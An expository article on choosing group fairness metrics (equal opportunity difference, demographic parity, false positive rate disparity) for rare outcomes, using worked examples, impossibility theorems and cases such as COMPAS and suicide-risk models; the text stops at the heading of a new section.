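# Choosing group fairness metrics when the predicted outcome is rare: equal opportunity difference, demographic parity and false positive rate disparity

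## The rates, the three metrics and the base rate

Group fairness metrics compare a classifier's results between groups of people, usually defined by race, sex or age. A classifier here is a model that flags people who probably have, or will have, some outcome, such as a disease or a loan default. Three of the best known metrics are equal opportunity difference, which compares the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags in each group; demographic parity difference, which compares the share of all people it flags; and false positive rate disparity, which compares the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. All three are calculated from the same few counts, but they can lead to very different conclusions about the same model, particularly when the outcome is rare.

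For example, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, tested a model that estimates a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer over the next 18 months from age, abdominal pain, weight change and two blood tests. They ran it on 350,677 patients of a Southern California health system, of whom 253 developed the cancer. In one analysis, they flagged for screening the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk in each racial or ethnic group. Their counts imply that, among patients who stayed free of the cancer, the model flagged 0.98% of White and Black patients and 0.99% of Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. An auditor who checked only these rates would miss the differences in the share of cancers the model caught. The best-performing version caught 33% of the cancers among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, about 25% among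 Black and White patients, and 16% among Hispanic patients, where it missed 66 of 79 cases.

Chen and colleagues flagged the same share of every group, and almost everyone they flagged was cancer-free, so the false positive rates were bound to be nearly equal. The detection rates are also based on few patients (the 33% is 7 out of 21), so chance may explain part of the gap between them.

### Counts, rates and thresholds

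For any one group, predictions and outcomes fill a table with four cells.

| | Model flags the person | Model does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the outcome | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed case |
| Person does not have the outcome | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Comparing two groups takes two of these tables, so eight counts in all. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, write six popular fairness measures, including the three discussed here, as formulas in those eight counts. The building blocks are five rates:

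| Rate | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | Share of the whole group that has the outcome | (TP + FN) / everyone |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Among people who have the outcome, the share the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Among people who do not have the outcome, the share the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Selection rate | Share of the whole group that the model flags | (TP + FP) / everyone |
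| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Among people flagged, the share who have the outcome | TP / (TP + FP) |

Medical papers usually call the TPR "sensitivity" and report specificity, which is one minus the FPR, instead of the FPR. In machine learning, the TPR is also called "recall" and the PPV is called "precision". The false negative rate, the share of real cases that the model misses, is one minus the TPR.

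The most important part of these formulas is the denominator. Among the Hispanic patients in the cancer study, the denominator is the 79 with cancer for the TPR and the 122,949 without it for the FPR. Detecting one more cancer would therefore have raised the TPR by 1.3 percentage points, while one more false alarm would have raised the FPR by less than 0.001 percentage points.

Unlike the other quantities in the table, the base rate describes the group and does not depend on the model. "Rare" here means a base rate of a few per cent or less, and many medical uses have base rates far below that. In the cancer study, the base rate was 0.07% overall, ranging from 0.05% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients to 0.11% among Black patients. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used data on 755,322 outpatient visits, 0.15%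 of which were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days.

The other four rates depend on both the model and a threshold. Most models produce a risk score, and someone has to choose the score above which the model flags a person. Raising this threshold can only shrink the set of people flagged, so the TPR and FPR each fall or stay the same. A strict threshold is one so high that the model flags few people. Some teams set the threshold to flag a fixed share of the population, such as the top 1% in the cancer study. Others use a fixed score, such as the 0.5 that Josselyn and colleagues used, which is the usual software default. With an outcome this rare, that default can leave nobody flagged. They report that one combined model, trained on mental health visits and tested on primary care visits, flagged no visits, so its PPV was undefined because the formula would have divided by zero.

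### The three metrics

Each of the three metrics compares one rate between two groups, A and B, as either a difference or a ratio. A difference of zero or a ratio of one means parity.

Equal opportunity difference is the TPR of group A minus the TPR of group B. The ratio form divides one by the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion as a relaxation of equalized odds, which requires both the TPR and the FPR to match across groups. Equal opportunity requires only the TPR to match. *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021) reports a large violation. Among the 5% of mental health visits that one model ranked as riskiest, researchers found nearly half of the eventual suicides by white patients but only about 7% of those by Black, American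 Indian and Alaska Native patients, a difference of some 40 percentage points and a ratio of roughly seven.

Demographic parity difference is the selection rate of group A minus that of group B, and the demographic parity ratio is one selection rate divided by the other. The "four-fifths rule" of US employment law sets a threshold of 0.8 on a ratio of this kind. Neither metric uses information about who actually has the outcome. With more than two groups, a common summary is the highest rate minus the lowest, or the lowest divided by the highest, but this single number doesn't show which groups produced the gap. The online course text *Group Fairness Metrics* uses a synthetic hiring data set in which a model selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, which gives a demographic parity difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.48.

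False positive rate disparity is the gap between two groups' FPRs. The term can mean either the difference or the ratio, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which it is. *fairmetrics*, a package for the statistical language R (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025), reports both. Its demonstration uses a model that predicts death within 28 days for hospital patients with respiratory failure. Among patients who survived, the model flagged 8% of the women and 3% of the men. The difference is only 0.05, but the ratio is 2.67.

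Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences to ratios because differences always lie between −1 and 1, run into division by zero less often and are easier to interpret. Ratios also change when one counts misses instead of hits. In the hiring example, the model wrongly rejected 36% of suitable non-binary applicants and 19% of suitable men. The gap is 17 points whether one compares rejections or acceptances, but suitable non-binary applicants were 1.9 times as likely as suitable men to be rejected and 0.79 times as likely to be accepted. A writer can therefore make the same gap look larger or smaller by choosing which ratio to report. However, a difference doesn't show how large the gap is relative to the rates being compared. A one-point gap is trivial between 80% and 81% but very large between 0.1% and 1.1%, and rare outcomes produce many rates that low.

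### Two meanings of "positive"

Hardt and colleagues suggest thinking of the positive outcome as the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan, getting into college or receiving a promotion. A positive prediction then means that the bank lends or the college admits. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, which explains the name. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) likewise restates the definition for "a single beneficial outcome".

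In most uses with rare outcomes, the positive outcome is something bad and a positive prediction is a warning. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies equal opportunity to a calculator for urinary tract infections in children, where it requires that children who have an infection be equally likely to get a high-risk result regardless of race. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) applies it to the worsening of kidney disease, arguing that a missed diagnosis harms the patient much more than a false alarm. The formula is the same as for loans. The word "opportunity" still fits when the flag leads to something the person would want, such as a test or a treatment, but it fits much less well when the flag leads to an investigation or a refusal.

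Swapping which outcome is coded as positive also swaps the metrics. If a lender codes default, the rarer event, as positive, an applicant who would have repaid but whom the model flags as a likely defaulter is a false positive. Requiring equal access to loans for people who would repay then means requiring equal false positive rates, even though the applicants and decisions are the same. Hardt and colleagues give "default on loan" as an example of the target in one passage and "not defaulting on a loan" in another.

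The same reversal occurs in medical imaging. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* covers models that label scans with diseases and also with "No Finding". The study focuses on false negative rates for the disease labels but on the false positive rate for "No Finding", because a false positive on that label is a sick patient whom the model has labeled healthy. So readers need to know what the positive label stands for before they can interpret a false positive rate. From here on, a positive is a person who has the outcome or whom the model flags for it, except where a source uses the word in the reverse sense.

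### Names and signs

Terminology varies between papers and software packages. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Python library Fairlearn, lists independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact as other names for demographic parity. Brzezinski et al. and Smith et al. both call the comparison of false positive rates "predictive equality". Smith et al. also define equal opportunity using false negative rates, so their difference has the opposite sign from one calculated with TPRs.

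The abbreviation "EO" is particularly ambiguous, because two papers could report the same label and value but have measured different things. In *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, the "EO gap" is the larger of two gaps between the sexes, one in sensitivity and the other in false positive rate. Fairlearn calls this the equalized odds difference, and it can exceed the equal opportunity difference. Josselyn and colleagues report an "equalized odds ratio" that is a ratio of true positive rates alone, whereas Fairlearn's function of nearly the same name also takes false positive rates into account.

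The sign of a gap depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between papers. The kidney disease paper subtracts each group's TPR from that of a reference group, while Brzezinski and colleagues subtract the unprotected group's rate from the protected group's. Fairlearn's demographic parity function discards the sign and returns an absolute gap, which can hide a change in which group is worse off. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained small neural networks to predict which people in a census data set earn more than $50,000 a year, with and without a constraint that pushed the selection rates of men and women together. High income is the positive label, and it is not rare. The TPR was on average 8.7 points higher for men without the constraint and 8.7 points higher for women with it. The individual runs varied by about five points either way, so the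 exact match is a coincidence, but an unsigned metric would have shown no change even though the disadvantage had moved from women to men.

### A worked example

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, have 10,000 people each. In each group, 100 people have the outcome and 9,900 do not, so the base rate is 1%. One model scores everyone, and its owner considers two thresholds.

At the strict threshold, the model flags 70 people in group A, 40 of them correctly. The TPR is 40 out of 100, or 40%, and the FPR is 30 out of 9,900, or 0.30%. The selection rate is 70 out of 10,000, or 0.70%, and the PPV is 40 out of 70, or 57%. In group B, the model flags 40 people, 20 of them correctly. At the lenient threshold, it finds 80 of the 100 cases in each group but produces 990 false positives in A and 1,485 in B.

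| | A, strict | B, strict | A, lenient | B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| False negatives | 60 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| False positives | 30 | 20 | 990 | 1,485 |
| True negatives | 9,870 | 9,880 | 8,910 | 8,415 |
| People flagged | 70 | 40 | 1,070 | 1,565 |
| TPR | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 0.30% | 0.20% | 10% | 15% |
| Selection rate | 0.70% | 0.40% | 10.7% | 15.65% |
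| PPV | 57% | 50% | 7.5% | 5.1% |

The three metrics follow directly. Differences are A minus B, in percentage points, and ratios are A divided by B.

| | Strict: difference | Strict: ratio | Lenient: difference | Lenient: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity (TPR) | 20 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Demographic parity (selection rate) | 0.30 | 1.75 | −4.95 | 0.68 |
| False positive rate disparity (FPR) | 0.10 | 1.50 | −5.00 | 0.67 |

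## How base rates tie the metrics together

Groups A and B in the worked example both had a base rate of 1%, but real groups usually differ. In the cancer study, the base rate among Black patients was about twice that among Asian and Pacific Islander patients. When base rates differ, a model's TPR, FPR and PPV cannot all match across the groups unless the model raises no false alarms or finds no cases. Which rate the gap appears in, and how visible it is, depends heavily on how common the outcome is.

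### One equation for four rates

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. The model flags TPR × pN of those who have it and FPR × (1 − p)N of those who do not. The PPV fixes the number of false alarms per case found, which is (1 − PPV) / PPV. At a PPV of 50% there is one false alarm for each case found, and at 10% there are nine. Therefore:

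[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the FPR gives an equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to analyze scores that predict reoffending:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The first factor is the odds of the outcome, which is the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any classifier and data set. For group A at the strict threshold, it gives an FPR of 0.0101 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30%, the same as the FPR found earlier by counting.

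Suppose a model has a TPR of 40% and a PPV of 50% in two new groups of 10,000 people each, C with a base rate of 2% and D with a base rate of 1%. In group C, it correctly flags 80 of the 200 cases and wrongly flags 80 of the other 9,800 people, an FPR of 0.82%. In group D, it correctly flags 40 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 40 of the other 9,900 people, an FPR of 0.40%. The ratio of the two FPRs is 2.02, which equals the odds of the outcome in C (0.02 / 0.98) divided by the odds in D (0.01 / 0.99).

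That ratio would be 2.02 for any TPR and PPV the two groups shared, but the difference depends on both values. Here it is 0.41 percentage points, and with a PPV of 10% it would be 3.7 points. An auditor could therefore find near parity using the difference or a twofold disparity using the ratio, even though the model finds the same share of cases in both groups and its flags are correct equally often in both.

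Equalizing the FPRs would make the groups unequal on another metric. The table shows three ways for C and D to satisfy the equation, with the FPR set to 0.5% wherever it is the same for both groups.

| Rates the groups share | TPR in C and D | FPR in C and D | PPV in C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and PPV | 40% and 40% | 0.82% and 0.40% | 50% and 50% |
| TPR and FPR | 40% and 40% | 0.50% and 0.50% | 62% and 45% |
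| FPR and PPV | 24.5% and 49.5% | 0.50% and 0.50% | 50% and 50% |

Equalizing FPRs that differ by less than half a percentage point creates a gap of 17 percentage points in PPV or 25 in TPR. If the PPVs are also equal, the model misses three quarters of the cases in the group with the higher base rate.

### The impossibility results

Chouldechova concludes that equal PPVs, which the paper calls predictive parity, are incompatible with equal false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ. Predictive parity resembles calibration, and Chouldechova (2016), the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, treated it as a consequence of calibration. The 2017 revision corrects this. Suppose that everyone above the cut-off has a true risk of either 20% or 60%, and that the scores match these risks in both groups. If the flagged people in one group are split evenly between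 the two risks, its PPV is 40%. If three quarters of those in the other group are at 20%, its PPV is 30%. The score is calibrated, but the PPVs differ because the groups have different mixes of risk above the cut-off.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

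- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a score of, say, 10%, one in ten has the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal TPRs and equal FPRs from yes-or-no flags to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, meaning that the available data fully determine every person's outcome.

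Their model assumes that the designer knows each person's features and what share of people with each combination of features have the outcome. People with the same features have the same chance of the outcome whichever group they belong to. The features may themselves reveal the group, which makes this assumption less restrictive. A scoring rule sorts people into bins by their features, possibly with some randomness, and gives each bin a score. Real designers know less, which makes the fairness conditions harder to meet. The result applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment.

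The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of cases in it. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, and so:

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If two groups have the same x and y but different odds, then y must be 1 and x must be 0, which means prediction is perfect.

The odds appear here as they do in Chouldechova's equation, and they have the same effect when outcomes are rare. If people with the outcome score 20% on average in both C and D, people without it must average 1.63% in C and 0.81% in D, again a ratio of 2.02. As long as the scores are calibrated and balanced for people with the outcome, the difference can never exceed 1.03 percentage points, however poor the model.

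Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the three conditions hold to within a small relative error, either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. "Nearly equal" refers to the absolute difference, and base rates of 2% and 1% differ by only 0.01. So the approximate theorem rules out very little for rare outcomes, even though the exact equation implies a twofold ratio.

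Demographic parity also conflicts with these conditions when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues note that groups with calibrated scores then cannot have the same average score. For yes-or-no predictions, *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) shows that groups with equal TPRs and FPRs cannot have equal selection rates if the predictions carry some information about the outcome. In the table's example with equal TPRs and FPRs, the selection rates are 1.3% in C and 0.9% in D.

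These theorems mostly treat fairness as something a model either has or lacks, whereas Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how large the violations must be in total. They consider the gaps between two groups in the TPR, the FPR, the PPV and the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. A weighted sum of these gaps equals what they call the total unfairness budget. The budget grows with the model's prediction error and with the difference between a group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of those who do not. A more accurate model therefore has a smaller budget, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one rate to another. In experiments on reoffending data, methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to widen another and to increase the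 total.

When the outcome is rare, the FPR gap gets much more weight than the TPR gap, because its weight depends on how many people do not have the outcome, while the TPR gap's weight depends on how many do. For groups C and D, one point of FPR gap counts as much toward the budget as 74 points of TPR gap. When C and D share the same TPR and PPV, the FPR gap of 0.41 points accounts for a quarter of the budget, and a gap of 0.6 points in the false omission rate accounts for the rest. This sum is not a measure of harm, since a model could miss most of one group's cases and barely change it. Elzayn and Goldin call their identity descriptive and leave open which gaps are ethically acceptable.

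### COMPAS, where the outcome is common

The best known dispute about these metrics concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because the flags were about equally reliable for both groups. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a medium or high score as a flag, support both claims.

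| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new offense within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |

Chouldechova's equation splits the FPR ratio of 1.91 into three factors. The odds of reoffending contribute 1.63, the higher TPR for Black defendants contributes 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV contributes 0.85, which lowers the ratio. If the score had the same TPR and PPV for Black defendants as for white defendants, the base rates alone would produce FPRs of 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. That gap of about 15 percentage points is larger than the 0.41 points between groups C and D, even though the odds ratio is smaller (1.63 versus 2.02), because the FPRs are much higher.

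The base rates in this table are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had wrongly kept 998 reoffenders assessed with COMPAS less than two years before the data ended, though it had correctly dropped non-reoffenders assessed in the same period. Removing the extra reoffenders cut the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed the PPV substantially. It did not change the FPR, which counts only people who do not reoffend, and it had little effect on the false negative rate. An error in the base rate can therefore distort a comparison of PPVs while barely affecting a comparison of error rates.

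Even when the outcome is rare, FPRs come close to zero only if the model flags few people. ProPublica also tested a COMPAS score for violent reoffending, which was much less common, at 14% among Black defendants and 9% among white defendants. The FPRs were still 38% and 18%, because the score flagged 41% of all Black defendants and 20% of all white defendants, and about four in five flags were wrong. When ProPublica counted only high scores on the general reoffending scale as flags, the FPRs fell to 16% and 5%. The difference between the groups roughly halved, but the ratio rose to about three.

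### Which group has the higher rates

Chouldechova's equation gives one rate if the others are known, but it does not determine which group has the higher TPR or FPR. In the 2016 version of the paper, Chouldechova says that the group with the higher base rate will "generally" have the higher FPR and the lower false negative rate. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, gives conditions that guarantee this pattern.

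One condition is monotonic calibration, which means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups, and that the outcome becomes more frequent as the score rises. The score does not have to be a probability and can, for example, run from 1 to 10.

The other is the monotone likelihood ratio property. It requires that the share of group C with a given score, divided by the share of group D with that score, never falls as the score rises, so that C is increasingly over-represented toward the top of the scale. Two bell curves with different averages satisfy this if they have the same spread, but not if their spreads differ, because the group with the wider spread is then over-represented at both ends. Camp needs the property to hold only for the model's own scores, so anyone with the scores can check it. It holds for COMPAS, and Camp cites evidence of it in models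 of loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions.

Under these conditions, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, TPR and FPR at any non-trivial threshold, roughly one that flags some people but not everyone. Its PPV is at least as high as the other group's. Conversely, if one group has a higher selection rate, TPR or FPR, it also has the higher base rate.

If group C is increasingly over-represented relative to group D at higher scores, a larger share of C lies above any threshold, so C has the higher selection rate. The same pattern holds among people who have the outcome. Because the score is calibrated, the same fraction of each group has the outcome at any given score, so C is still increasingly over-represented at higher scores and has the higher TPR. The same argument applies to people without the outcome, so C also has the higher FPR. Unequal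 risk distributions alone can therefore produce a TPR gap, even if each score means the same thing in both groups.

The theorem assumes one threshold for everybody, so it does not cover the analysis in which Chen and colleagues flagged the top 1% of each group separately. In that analysis, Asian and Pacific Islander patients had the lowest base rate but the highest detection rate, which does not contradict Camp.

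### How large the gaps must be

Camp also derives minimum sizes for the gaps. At any given threshold, at least one of these two statements must be true:

- The false negative rate of the lower-base-rate group, divided by that of the higher-base-rate group, is at least the ratio of their base rates.
- The FPR of the higher-base-rate group, divided by that of the lower-base-rate group, is at least the ratio of the shares of people without the outcome (the lower-base-rate group's share divided by the other's).

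| | Minimum at base rates of 2% and 1% | Minimum at COMPAS base rates | Actual COMPAS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rates | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.70 |
| False positive rates | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.91 |

COMPAS exceeds both minimums. At base rates of 2% and 1%, the minimum for false negative rates is still substantial, but the minimum for false positive rates is only 0.99 / 0.98, or about 1.01, which rates of 0.404% and 0.400% would meet.

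The reason is easier to see in counts per group member. The FPR bound holds exactly when the higher-base-rate group has at least as many false alarms per member as the other group. Converting these counts to FPRs means dividing by the people without the outcome instead of by everyone, which changes almost nothing when 98% or 99% of people don't have the outcome. The bound on false negative rates holds exactly when the lower-base-rate group has at least as many missed cases per member as the other group. Converting these counts to rates means dividing by the people with the outcome, which changes the comparison a great deal because their share of one group is twice their share of the other.

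With a strict threshold, usually only the weaker of the two guarantees applies. A false negative rate cannot exceed 100%, so one group's rate can be double the other's only if the model misses at most half of the cases in the higher-base-rate group. Models that flag few people often miss more than half. The FPR bound must then hold, but it guarantees only that the groups' FPRs differ by a factor of at least 1.01. The actual disparity may be much larger.

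Selection rates have a similar pair of bounds, but a strict threshold has the opposite effect on them. Either the higher-base-rate group's selection rate is at least twice the other group's, or the unflagged share of the lower-base-rate group is at least 1.01 times that of the higher-base-rate group. If the model flags less than 1% of the higher-base-rate group, more than 99% of that group is unflagged, and the other group's unflagged share cannot be 1.01 times as large. A calibrated model with one strict threshold must therefore have selection rates that differ by a factor of at least two, so its demographic parity ratio cannot be close to one.

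Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, reaches a weaker conclusion without assuming anything about the shape of the score distributions. The positive outcome there is a good one, such as repaying a loan, but the algebra is the same. When prediction is imperfect, the group with the lower base rate can match the other group's TPR only if it makes up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people with the outcome, or if its predictions are more accurate, with a higher negative predictive value (the share of unflagged people who do not have the outcome) and a PPV at least as high.

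With rare outcomes, the requirement on negative predictive value (NPV) is easy to meet, because almost nobody in the lower-base-rate group has the outcome. In the example where C and D share the same TPR and PPV, the NPV is 98.8% for C and 99.4% for D. The requirement on PPV is harder to meet. Under Camp's conditions, the lower-base-rate group's PPV is never higher than the other group's and is usually lower. Reich suggests collecting more data about the lower-base-rate group to make predictions for it more accurate.

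### Error-rate gaps as evidence of bias

Camp concludes that these metrics are so sensitive to differences in risk distributions that, where people expect such differences, their ability to measure unfairness seems "extremely limited, if not non-existent". For example, a hypothetical county might have defendants with the same scores as those in the COMPAS data, except that police arrest Black residents far more often for minor offenses. These arrests add many low-risk Black defendants, most of whom neither reoffend nor get flagged. The FPR for Black defendants falls toward that for white defendants, so the disparity shrinks because police have treated Black residents worse. This can happen with any rare outcome, since the FPR's denominator consists mostly of low-risk people and depends on who enters the data.

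Another of Camp's examples is a screening program for people at the highest risk of a disease. If the threshold is low enough, the group with the much lower base rate has a much higher false negative rate. If the designers equalize the false negative rates, the higher-risk group loses the most screening relative to its need. Camp finds it unreasonable to call the original model unfair to the lower-risk group merely because the disease is less common in that group.

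This argument is convincing for models that are calibrated in both groups. If a model underestimates one group's risk, the theorem does not apply, and a low TPR in that group may come from the model itself. The theorem helps to detect such cases. If the group with the higher base rate has the lower TPR at a common threshold, and chance does not explain it, then at least one of Camp's two conditions must be false. Calibration also depends on the recorded outcome. COMPAS was approximately calibrated to new arrests and charges, which are an imperfect record of who committed crimes.

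Camp also argues against using the results as a preliminary test before comparing error rates, or to set an expected range for the gaps. It is still necessary to check how well a model performs in each group and what harm it might do. Camp wants developers to find out why the groups' risks differ and to make sure that people use the model in ways that narrow those differences.

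## Why strict thresholds shrink false positive rate differences

In the worked example, the strict threshold left a TPR difference of 20 percentage points between groups A and B but an FPR difference of only 0.1 points. The FPR difference could not have exceeded 0.71 points, because the model flagged only 70 of the 10,000 people in A and 40 of the 10,000 in B. False positives are counted only among flagged people, so a model that flags few people in every group has FPRs close to zero, and the differences between them are small. This happens often with rare outcomes, because people have several reasons to use strict thresholds for them.

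### Where strict thresholds come from

The default threshold of 0.5 can be strict unintentionally, because scores for rare outcomes seldom reach it. If the scores are calibrated in the strong sense, their average equals the base rate, which is 0.15% in the suicide-attempt data of Josselyn and colleagues. At most 0.3% of visits could then score 0.5 or more, because a larger share would alone raise the average above 0.15%.

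Other thresholds depend on how many people staff can follow up. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a suicide prevention program called REACH VET, whose model uses health records to estimate each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. Every month, the program lists the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk, and coordinators at each facility work with clinicians to contact them and write safety plans (Government Executive, *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025). The list included about 6,800 veterans a month in 2021 (*Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, 2025).

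The VA focused on the top 0.1% because that group's suicide rate was 30 times the average, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025). A fixed share also limits the workload for coordinators, some of whom told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to engage veterans who do not respond.

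Clinicians may also want a reasonable share of alerts to be correct, and for a rare outcome that requires a very strict threshold. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk*, compared several models on Maryland records of 1,944 people who died by suicide and 846,542 living hospital patients. These are their results for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees:

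| Patients flagged | PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8% | 87% | 9.8% |
| Top 1% | 15.5% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Top 0.1% | 96% | 47% | 0.01% |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 0.1% cuts the TPR by almost half but the FPR by a factor of hundreds. Kitchen and colleagues consider the top 10% impractical because it flags tens of thousands of patients, too many to intervene on. They also scored the three thresholds with a formula that weights PPV against TPR. The top 0.1% scored best when PPV counted ten times as much as TPR. When the weights were reversed, the top 1% scored best, ahead of the top 10%.

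Chouldechova's equation shows why a high PPV forces the FPR down. Since the TPR cannot exceed 100%:

FPR ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

At a base rate of 0.15%, a model whose flags are correct at least one time in ten has an FPR of at most 1.4%. If the flags are correct at least half the time, the FPR is at most 0.15%. The 0.15% limit also applies to a calibrated model with the default 50% cut-off, because everyone it flags has a risk of at least 50%.

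Developers can choose a lenient threshold. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, set the threshold of a postpartum depression model below 0.5. They assumed that false alarms would do little harm because a flag led to patient education, social work referrals or lifestyle counseling.

### The ceiling and its derivation

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and let s be the selection rate. The model flags sN people. Even if every one of those flags is wrong, it raises no more than sN false alarms. The group has (1 − p)N people without the outcome, so:

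FPR ≤ s / (1 − p)

A group's false positive rate (FPR) can be no higher than its selection rate divided by 1 − p, where p is the group's base rate. When the outcome is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so this maximum is roughly the selection rate. For example, if a model flags 0.5% of each of two groups with a 1% base rate, each group's FPR is at most 0.005 / 0.99, or about 0.505%, so the two FPRs can differ by at most about 0.505 percentage points.

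A strict threshold keeps the FPR difference small no matter how much the groups' TPRs differ. Suppose groups E and F have 10,000 people each, including 100 with the outcome, and the model flags 50 people in each group. All 50 flags are correct in E and all 50 are wrong in F. The TPR is then 50% in E and 0% in F, the largest gap possible with this many flags, but the FPRs are 0% and 0.505%, a difference of about half a percentage point.

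An exact version of the formula shows how little the FPR reflects missed cases. Of the sN people flagged, TPR × pN have the outcome and the rest are false alarms, so:

FPR = (s − p × TPR) / (1 − p)

If two groups have the same base rate and the same selection rate, the FPR difference is the TPR difference multiplied by the odds of the outcome, with the opposite sign. For E and F, the odds are about 0.0101, so a TPR gap of 50 points produces an FPR gap of 0.505 points. At a base rate of 0.15%, even a TPR gap of 100 points would produce an FPR gap of only 0.15 points.

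When selection rates differ, each group's FPR has its own ceiling, and the FPR difference cannot exceed the higher one. That ceiling can be high for a small group, because a rule that flags 0.1% of a whole population can flag a much larger share of one small group, as REACH VET does with veterans who have been involved with the criminal legal system. In a group that makes up half the population, the same rule can flag at most 0.2% of members.

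Fixed tolerances make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues count several difference metrics as fair if they fall between −0.1 and 0.1, a range they take from earlier research. With a base rate of 1%, a model that flags less than 9.9% of each group would always pass this test for the FPR difference. Another of their metrics, average odds difference, is the mean of the FPR and TPR differences. If the FPR difference is close to zero, this mean is about half the TPR difference, so a model's TPR could be 19 percentage points higher for one group than for the other and the model would still pass.

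### Why the ratio survives

In the worked example, one group's FPR is 1.5 times the other's at both thresholds, though B's is the higher one only at the lenient threshold. The difference is 0.1 points at the strict threshold, which looks negligible, and 5 points at the lenient one. Lowering both FPRs by the same factor shrinks their difference but leaves their ratio unchanged.

REACH VET provides a real example. Harris and colleagues calculated its risk scores for five months in 2018 and compared all VA patients with those who had recently used the VA's programs for people in prison, in jail or before the courts. The model was built to predict suicide deaths, but the team also counted suicide attempts, which are much more common. Subtracting the legal-involved veterans from the total gives these monthly averages for attempts and deaths combined:

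| | Legal-involved veterans | Other VA patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 49,101 | 6,228,008 |
| Patients flagged | 739 | 5,537 |
| Suicide attempts or deaths | 178 | 2,058 |
| TPR | 28% | 13% |
| FPR | 1.41% | 0.08% |

The FPR difference is 1.3 percentage points, which would pass a 10-point tolerance easily. The ratio is about 17.

The FPR ratio avoids the shrinkage, but it is calculated only from people who do not have the outcome, so even a large ratio does not show which group's cases the model misses more often. Legal-involved veterans, like group A at the strict threshold, have both the higher FPR and the higher TPR. An auditor who took a high FPR as the sign of disadvantage would conclude that the model treats these groups worse, even though it finds a larger share of their cases. Detection can also be unequal when the FPR ratio is 1. If the model in the worked example had raised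 30 false alarms in group B instead of 20, the ratio would have been exactly 1, but the model would still have found 40% of the cases in group A and 20% in group B.

### Suicide attempts at UMass Memorial

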